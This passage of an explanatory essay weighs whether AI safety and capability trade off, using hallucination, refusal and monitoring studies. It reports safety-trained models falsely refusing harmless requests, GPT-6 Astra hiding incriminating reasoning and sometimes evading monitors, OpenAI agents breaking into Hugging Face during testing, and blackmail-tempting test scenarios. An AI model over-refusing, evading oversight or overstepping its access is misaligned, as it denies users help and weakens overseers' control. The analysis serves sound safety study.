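Sun and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. On these averages it nearly does, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell six points on one coding test, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The correction formula also seems to explain only part of the success. Without it, the same model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500, a much smaller loss than Huang and colleagues had seen with short refusals. Training on reasoning alongside safety may by itself prevent much of the loss, as training on ordinary text did for InstructGPT.

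Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of them before safety training, while the version with the safety score of 92.8 refused 47.7%. When the researchers added harmless examples to the training, false refusals fell to 22.3%, but the average on two of the safety tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

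Tests of mathematics and coding can't detect false refusals of harmless questions, because these tests contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse. False refusals resemble unnecessary abstention on factual questions, since in both cases the model could have helped and didn't. Whether they count as lost capability depends partly on the definition. Under the definition used here they don't, because the model can still answer, but they make the product less useful either way.

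OpenAI reports that a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. Astra is also more capable. The comparison shows that a developer can improve safety, helpfulness and capability from one release to the next. But OpenAI changed much more than the safety training between the two models, so the comparison can't show whether Astra would have been even more capable without the safety training.

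### What safety costs in computation

Safety training can take very little computation. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on eight Nvidia H200 chips in about 10 minutes with the short refusals and 15 with the long ones. More careful methods need more computation. Sun and colleagues had a second AI model grade the answers, added thousands of reasoning and safety problems to choose from, and used 1,024 chips to apply their method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. A developer can therefore avoid some loss of capability by spending more on computation.

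Safeguards that run throughout a model's use probably matter more to the budget. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, which the company says has a "significant compute cost". The Next Web (2026) puts the overhead at 20%. If the supply of chips were fixed, about 83% of them would be left to serve customers.

Astra competed on price despite the monitoring overhead. Artificial Analysis found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task ($3.26, compared with $7.63). This comparison does not show what Astra would have cost without monitoring, or what OpenAI's engineers would have built if they had not been working on monitoring. An estimate of the full cost would have to include that forgone work and subtract whatever the safeguards earn by attracting cautious customers or save by preventing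 an expensive accident.

### Whether reasoning training raises hallucination

Training for capability can also make a model less safe. For example, s1.1-32B gave harmful answers more often after its reasoning training. For hallucination, the best-known case is o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

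OpenAI's published hallucination rates for this test appear to be shares of all questions, unlike AA-Omniscience's rates. The last two columns are calculated on that assumption.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI says o3 makes more right claims and more wrong ones because it makes more claims overall. Consistent with this, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1 did, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. It had more knowledge and also guessed more readily. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less knowledge.

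Comparing o1 with o3 does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because both models had been through large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning. OpenAI said that more research was needed to find the cause of the difference. The difference was much smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 got 44% of answers wrong and o3 got 51% wrong.

This comparison lacks a controlled test, which Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and rewarded only correct answers. Before and after training, they gave the models questions with no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

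In one of these questions, someone writes down consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Shi and colleagues removed the condition that the list starts with 1, which makes many answers possible. A model with the usual training assumed, without saying so, that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is only one of the possible answers.

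Abstention fell in all four models after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The reward explains this well, since "I don't know" never earned a point, as in the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for abstaining on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy was lower than with the usual training on school mathematics (85% versus 90%) and on a small set of competition problems (50% versus 57%), but was 72% with both methods on MATH-500. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to abstain until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

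Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although the added problems were all mathematical. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. The result may not show this, because all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well. In a sample of the supposedly unanswerable training problems, about 13% failed the researchers' check, and some of those could still be solved.

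Other studies find the same effect beyond mathematics. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a review of work on reasoning and reliability, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that called for a tool the models did not have. Reasoning training made the models more likely to act as though a suitable tool existed, even when that training used only school mathematics. Telling the models not to do this helped little, and a training method that did help made them less useful. Yin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off with no known resolution.

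Training can partly resolve this tradeoff, at least for ordinary questions. *REIN* (2026) trained reasoning models to review their work before answering and rewarded them for abstaining when none of their attempts was correct. This cut its measure of hallucination by 58% to 72%, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions on average. *KARL* adjusted the reward to what the model knew. Accuracy rose about as fast as with a reward for correct answers alone, and the model abstained much more often. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training on examples and then by reinforcement can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it, but that researchers still disagree about the effect of the full sequence.

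### Training to reason and taking time to reason

Training a model to reason is different from letting a trained model reason for longer before it answers, and the evidence that longer reasoning increases hallucination is much weaker. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but that allowing more reasoning did not raise the rate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, but this comparison is less certain because the model tended to run out of space before it finished at the medium and high settings.

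*HalluWorld* (2026) asks models about simulated worlds in which the researchers know every fact. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions with reasoning off and on 4.8% to 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 7.7% to 8.1% with it. Most of that small increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from about 20% to as much as 27%. The rates did not climb steadily as the models reasoned more, as they should have if extra reasoning were the main cause of hallucination.

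Results for later commercial models also suggest that a model can guess less without losing reasoning ability. More than a year after o3, GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed on nearly all the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra roughly halved that rate and scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. If the index used its present weights in September, about two and a half of those points came from AA-Omniscience. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the cause of these changes.

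Astra did become harder to monitor, which also matters for safety, even though OpenAI judges it to be better aligned overall. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

### Steering towards truthfulness

Some methods of reducing hallucination may directly weaken other kinds of safety. Mahmoud and colleagues adjusted the activations of Llama 3 8B as it answered, in a direction that made its answers on TruthfulQA more accurate. They measured how often the adjusted model complied with harmful requests from two standard tests, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. An adjustment strength of 0 is the unadjusted model.

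| Strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Compliance rises sharply only under strong steering, but mild steering achieves very little. Up to a strength of 2, compliance stays below 3% on both tests. The TruthfulQA gain at a strength of 2 is 1.2 points, which amounts to fewer than ten questions because Mahmoud and colleagues used only a held-out part of the benchmark's 817. The first substantial gain, at a strength of 3, comes with a jump in compliance to 28% on one test and 41% on the other.

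The trade-off here is between truthfulness and refusal, and neither is quite a capability. Steering adds no facts to the model, and both truthfulness and refusal count as safety in the broad sense. Only refusal counts in the narrow sense, so someone using that definition would see a large loss of safety and a modest improvement in quality.

The result is compatible with the finding by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that truthfulness and refusal are almost uncorrelated across models. A correlation across models reflects what many developers chose to train for, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues changed one model in one particular way and did nothing to protect its refusals.

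As a remedy, they propose identifying the features inside the model associated with refusal and preventing further training from altering them. This resembles the method in *SAVeR²*, except that it protects safety from other training instead of protecting reasoning from safety training. When they used it to train Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 46% to 83%, while compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.8% to 0.6% on AdvBench and from 0.3% to zero on StrongREJECT. A standard training method gave nearly the same accuracy, 81%, but compliance rose to 2.9% on AdvBench and 1.0% on StrongREJECT.

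On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the protected model improved slightly, from 34.8% to 36.5%, without becoming less safe. But Mahmoud and colleagues tested the remedy only on this kind of training, not on the steered model, where the damage was greatest. It remains unclear whether a strongly steered model could keep its gain of 6 to 12 points if it also kept refusing harmful requests.

### A trade-off that disappeared with more models

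Comparisons across models can also mislead when they include only a handful of models, because a strong correlation can arise by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and combined two tests of academic knowledge into a rough measure of capability.

More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer service tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But they tended to behave less safely in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour there was −0.44, though with 21 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to zero. Read literally, this result means that the safer models were less capable, but the evidence is thin.

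Two of the benchmarks, AgentHarm and R-Judge, seemed at first to conflict. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and scores it as safer the fewer it completes. In R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents' work and judges whether each one is unsafe. Wang and colleagues used R-Judge to measure the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised as harmless.

A trade-off between these scores is plausible, because a model that treats everything as unsafe would refuse harmful tasks and also raise false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern, with the best AgentHarm score of any model, 0.89, and the worst score for recognising harmless records, 0.04. R-Judge's usual headline score penalises false alarms only lightly. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced valid results.

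In the first seven models, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.64, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. With only seven models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in magnitude. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, had the best score for recognising harmless records, 0.97, and still scored 0.77 on AgentHarm.

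Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a researcher who started with different models could have reported that the two kinds of safety go together. Even 18 models are too few to settle the question, because leaving out one developer's models shifts the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

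## The argument that the split does harm, and the replies

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guesses less than its predecessor, handles harmful requests more safely and is also more capable. Results like this lead some researchers and company leaders to think that people should stop sorting work on AI into "safety" and "capability". Their reasons differ, but together they make the following argument:

1. The same piece of work often makes AI both safer and more capable.
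2. We therefore can't tell from the label "safety" or "capability" whether the work reduces harm overall.
3. People still use the labels to decide what to fund, whom to credit and what to publish, and they make worse decisions as a result.
4. So people should drop the labels and judge each piece of work by its effect on each risk.

Some of the best evidence for the overlap comes from Ren and colleagues, who defend the distinction. They found that general capability had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with scores on two benchmarks of how well chat models satisfy human preferences, which many developers treat as a measure of alignment. The correlations were 77.7% and 88.8% for two benchmarks from research on "scalable oversight", which aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

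The evidence that the labels lead to bad decisions is mostly anecdotal. Ngo (2024) mentions in *Defining alignment research* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its theoretical work on AI agents secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities. If that work would mostly have made AI safer, the secrecy was a loss. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a common view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. That view can exclude research that aims to reduce harm by other methods. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue over "alignment" and "capabilities" are often really asking whether someone is a good person for doing the research. None of these examples shows how much money or effort the labels have wasted.

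### Altman's "false dichotomy"

The best-known version of the argument comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that OpenAI often has to make progress on safety and capabilities together, and that it is "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". In support, he said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

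He then added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. Nobody can tell whether it has increased without measuring the two separately. He is arguing for working on both at once, and he assumes that they are different things.

Altman went further at the TED conference in April 2025. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI safety*, he said that safety and capability were "increasingly becoming one dimensional" and that "a good product is a safe product". He was talking about AI agents, which people won't use if they fear one might empty their bank account.

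This argument is partly right about hallucination, since few lawyers will keep paying for a research tool that invents rulings. But it covers only harms that customers notice and dislike. A criminal who wants malware is better served by a model that writes it, and a user who enjoys flattery may prefer a sycophantic model. In the same conversation, Altman named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control as big risks, and few people choose a chatbot based on how well its developer guards against them.

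By September 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, Altman was saying that safety could hold the product back. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that he expected progress on alignment and safety to determine how fast OpenAI moved from then on. He had said something similar about agents in 2025, so he may not have changed his mind. Either way, OpenAI would never have to wait for safety if it came automatically with a more capable model.

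People who want to keep the distinction reply that without it, a company can sell any product improvement as safety. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, came close to doing this on a podcast in December 2025. *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) reports his claim that AI is getting safer as it gets stronger, because developers are putting the extra computing power, which Nvidia sells, into reasoning, self-correction and fewer hallucinations. Fewer hallucinations do make AI safer in the broad sense. But Huang was answering fears of an AI takeover, and a model that hallucinates less may be just as able to escape human control.

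Another reply is that safety budgets don't need to fund work on reliability, because customers already pay for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". But some safety work doesn't attract customers. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, Amodei said that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves" with its safety work. That work would ease the pressure if making a product safer always made it more appealing to customers.

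This reply is stronger for some parts of hallucination than for others. Customers pay for improvements they can see, and they can easily see that a model knows more or can search the web. But leaderboards that count only correct answers don't show the benefit of guessing less. The market may therefore underpay for abstention, and a funder could correct this fairly cheaply by supporting tests that penalize wrong answers.

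Altman's point about OpenAI's most capable models suggests that safety research depends on progress in capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that even if it does, racing leaves less time for safety research. If companies replace their models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before a more powerful one arrives. They can keep studying an old model, but what they learn may come too late for its successor. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety.

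### Critch and the uses of safety research

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the more radical claim that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. He argues that the effect of an advance depends on who uses it and for what, so an advance in safety can leave humanity less safe. An AI system that obeys its user will help a user who is building something dangerous, and tools for understanding models help developers build more powerful ones. Truthfulness is another of his examples, because a truthful system will also give true answers to someone who is building an unsafe AI.

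Critch thinks that advances in safety and alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately use them to make better products. He does not assume that this is always bad, because powerful AI might improve more suddenly if people developed it only after computing power had become much more abundant. He advises researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. He also warns that large alliances have an incentive to blur words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security", because vague words attract more allies.

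A defender of the distinction can accept all of Critch's examples. Suppose a company builds a system that does exactly what its user wants, and the user wants to commit fraud. The company has solved the problem of making the system do what users want but not the problem of preventing harm, and it needs separate words for them. Evans and colleagues similarly separated truthfulness from alignment. Research can also be worth doing because it helps on average, even if it sometimes backfires.

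A more practical objection is that people are bad at making the predictions Critch asks for. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* discusses researchers who admit their work advances capabilities but say it advances alignment more. Most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, so a researcher can reach almost any conclusion, and will want to conclude that the work is good.

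The commenter was criticising people who use the distinction, but the objection applies at least as strongly to those who would replace it. Someone who has to forecast a project's effect on misuse, accidents, competition between companies and the pace of progress has many more chances to reach a convenient answer. The before-and-after figures that Wei and colleagues published for abstention training leave little room for wishful thinking because they were measured, though they don't show who will use the method.

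### Ngo's definition of alignment research

Ngo thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems but poor descriptions of research. One reason is that important discoveries spread in ways nobody foresees. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws that govern objects on Earth. Similarly, training on human feedback made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks.

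Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most existing alignment research as useless or harmful. Ngo adds that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters for powerful general AI. It improves performance on some fairly narrow task, and he calls it "applications research".

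He proposes sorting research by two features instead of by its effects. One is whether it deals with a model's average behaviour or its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. The other is whether it tries to understand what happens inside the model or only to make the model work. Training ever larger models is his main example of research that deals with average behaviour and aims only to make the model work. The mathematical theory of agents is at the opposite extreme. He calls research closer to the training extreme "capabilities research" and research closer to the theory extreme "alignment research".

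By this definition, little of the work on hallucination is alignment research. A hallucination rate is an average over thousands of questions, and larger models, web search and abstention training are all meant to improve averages. MASK comes closer because it tests models under pressure to lie, but it evaluates only what they write. Probes meant to detect a model's beliefs do use its internal activations, but most have been better at detecting ordinary errors than rare, deliberate lies.

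So Ngo keeps the distinction but treats it as a spectrum, and he would like more researchers to move towards the alignment end. A commenter on his post suggests a related contrast between "fragile" and "robust" methods. Fragile methods are good enough if people can tolerate failures and fix each one as it appears, but robust methods are necessary if people can't tolerate even one.

Most hallucinations are failures that people can tolerate, so a developer can release a chatbot, collect its wrong answers and train the next version to avoid them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this approach as "learning from iterative deployment". It works very well for invented dates and citations, but it would not work for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it failed. Success with hallucination is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will prevent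 a catastrophe.

In a discussion titled *Alignment and capabilities*, one participant goes further and denies that the distinction is fuzzy. The participant says that alignment, in its original, strict sense, covers only methods that keep working after AI becomes much more capable than people and their organisations. Abstention training, as Wei and colleagues did it, would probably fail that standard, because it needs a grader who already has the right answers. This definition is clear, but it excludes most of what companies now call alignment, including nearly everything they do about hallucination.

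### Safety as a property of models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. This challenges both sides, which tend to assume that safety is a property of models. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, have to be outside the model.

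*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar difference between two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models is mainly "upstream", because it considers dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

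In these terms, a score on AA-Omniscience is an upstream measurement, and a fake ruling that reaches a judge is a downstream failure. A law firm that checks every citation can safely use a model that another firm can't. So whether a lower hallucination rate makes anyone safer depends partly on how law firms check the model's output, which no test of the model can measure.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, agrees that many safety measures belong outside the model but argues that some belong inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this in the case of hallucination. They say their essay is mainly about misuse and doesn't cover people's overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice. They write that "studying models makes sense" for understanding those harms, and they cite an investigation in which most models often gave wrong answers about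 elections. Fixing hallucination in the model also makes practical sense, because one developer can reduce the errors that reach every law firm, whereas each firm has to check citations itself.

### Misuse

Anyone who argues for judging work by its effect on each risk has to account for the side effects of greater reliability. The most obvious is that a model that knows more can also help people do more harm. Ren and colleagues measured this in 2024 with WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They reversed the scores so that models scored higher for knowing less. The correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so the more capable models nearly always had more hazardous knowledge.

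More capable models were also slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, with correlations between −28% and −43% on three tests, most of them weak by the researchers' own standard. The results still count against Huang's claim that AI gets safer as it gets stronger.

The correlations are with general capability, not hallucination, so the side effect depends on how a developer reduces hallucination. A larger model knows more about poisons as well as harmless subjects. Abstention training adds no knowledge, though it might help a malicious user a little, because a model that admits ignorance does not waste the user's time with an invented step in a chemical recipe.

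The importance of the extra knowledge is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that would-be bioterrorists can already find the information online and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing the organisms and spreading them. They recommend measuring "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. But they wrote this in March 2024, and the hacking ability OpenAI has since found in Astra goes well beyond looking things up.

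Truthfulness also protects people from disinformation less than we might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. Someone spreading disinformation could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context.

### Less checking

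Another possible side effect is that people stop checking a model that is usually right. Suppose a lawyer asks the starting model from the earlier example 100 questions. It gives 50 wrong answers, and the lawyer catches 90% of them, so five get through. The version with web search gives only 15 wrong answers. But if the lawyer trusts it more and misses over a third of them, the lawyer's work will contain more errors than it did with the starting model.

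More generally, let w be the number of wrong answers and c the share that the user catches. The number that get through is

w × (1 − c)

An improvement from w₀ to w₁ backfires only if the share of errors that the user misses rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls:

(1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀) > w₀ / w₁

This effect has a limit, because the user can't miss more errors than the model makes. In the example, a model with fewer than five wrong answers per 100 would be an improvement even if the lawyer stopped checking altogether. For people who never check, any reduction in errors is a gain. The lawyers in the Nevada case, whose corrected brief contained more fake rulings, seem to have checked almost nothing.

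The formula leaves out two things that could make matters worse. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people may use a more reliable tool more often or for more serious work. If the lawyer still catches 90% of the errors but asks four times as many questions, six false statements will get through instead of five. The lawyer also gets many more correct answers, so the change could still be worthwhile.

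Researchers could test how much people actually relax by giving similar groups of lawyers or doctors the same tool with different error rates, then counting the errors that end up in their finished work. A hallucination score can't show this, because it measures only w.

Good calibration could reduce the problem by showing people which answers to check. Suppose a user has time to check 50 of 100 answers from either of the two calibrated models described earlier, which both get 60 right. The first model is 60% confident in every answer, so the user has to choose at random and finds about 20 of the 40 errors. The second is 30% confident in half of its answers, and the user can find 35 of the 40 errors by checking that half. A user of the second model can therefore safely check less, which greater accuracy alone would not allow because it doesn't show where the errors are likely to be.

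### A longer climb

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work may make an eventual disaster worse. They compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for the chalk when she is four feet up, and it will help her grip the rock for longer but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her is a mistake, because she will fall from higher up.

They then apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

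- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- **Comparison:** if people add safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- **Common decency:** people should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not add the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues know how implausible this sounds, and present the argument as a puzzle in which supporters of safety work must decide which premise to reject.

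Whether delaying a disaster does harm depends largely on how certain the disaster is. Suppose the damage from a first disaster doubles with every year of progress, and a safety measure delays the disaster from year three to year five. The damage rises from 8 units to 32. If the disaster is certain, the measure makes it four times as bad. But if the measure might also prevent the disaster entirely, it reduces the expected damage as long as the probability of disaster falls below 8/32, or 25%. If the damage instead grew by one unit a year, from 3 units to 5, any probability below 60% would be enough. These calculations leave out any value of the two extra years without a disaster.

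Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They also expect safeguards to become harder to perfect as the possible damage grows, since safety requires precision and damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain.

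One could also deny that the first failure matters most. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, when we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be on the town and much bigger. They reply that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plans, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones.

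Hallucination fits their argument only indirectly. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so an invented citation does not count. They also exempt ordinary precautions, such as labeling medicines in hospitals, because these do not help anyone build something more dangerous. Reducing hallucination could help someone do that if it made AI seem trustworthy. Cappelen and colleagues mention that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which could bring dangerous AI sooner.

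That is plausible, but it is true of anything that makes AI sell better, including faster answers and lower prices. Larger models and web search probably attract at least as much money as abstention training does. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about commercial success in general, but little reason to avoid the hallucination research that has the best claim to be safety work. Some of that research could even help people stop the climb. If agents reported honestly on their own work, their developers would be more likely to notice a serious problem before it became a disaster.

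### Effects on each risk

Under the argument against the split, work should be judged by its effect on each risk. The table applies this standard to three ways of reducing false statements. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections, and only some rest on direct measurements.

| Effect on | More knowledge | Better-judged abstention | More honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
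| Errors that users receive | Usually fewer | Far fewer, but also some lost answers | Fewer when the model knows the truth |
| Help to malicious users | More | Slightly more, through fewer false leads | Little change |
| Checking by users | May fall | May fall, but users learn what the model doesn't know | Easier to direct at the right places |
| Investment in more powerful AI | Probably more | Probably somewhat more | Probably somewhat more |
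| Human oversight of AI agents | Small gain | Some gain | Largest gain |

The most certain entries in the table are the gains for ordinary users. A lawyer who receives 13 or 15 false statements instead of 50 is better off unless they become much more careless. The gains to oversight are less certain but could matter more, because supervisors of AI agents rely partly on the agents' reports to decide what to inspect. The downsides are greatest for added knowledge, which is also the improvement companies have the strongest reasons to make anyway.

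### Which premises hold

The same work often advances both safety and capability, but the overlap varies a great deal. It is large for knowledge and much smaller for abstention, as Wei and colleagues showed by changing only the reward. In the MASK results, more capable models were no more honest. To justify abolishing the distinction, the same work would have to advance both almost always, and it does not.

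We also can't tell from the label whether work reduces harm overall. The defenders mostly accept this. They use the distinction more modestly, to steer scarce safety effort towards flaws that will remain in larger models. A funder can use it that way without believing that everything called "safety" is good.

The claim that the labels cause bad decisions is the weakest part of the argument. Safetywashing is a real example of the problem, but critics of the split blame the "safety" label, because people can gain by applying it to their work, while defenders blame the lack of a test for when it applies. Removing the label would not remove the incentive, since a company could just as easily claim that its larger model "reduces the risk of misinformation". That claim would be true, but it would omit that the same model would also help someone planning a cyberattack.

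Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would also require that people can estimate the effect on each risk well enough to act on it. They can estimate some effects of reducing hallucination, such as the number of wrong answers and the loss of correct ones, but they can guess only roughly at the effects on checking, investment and the timing of disasters. Looking at each risk is still good advice, because it stops a company from counting only the benefits. But it works best when people measure safety and capability separately, as Altman's ratio also requires.
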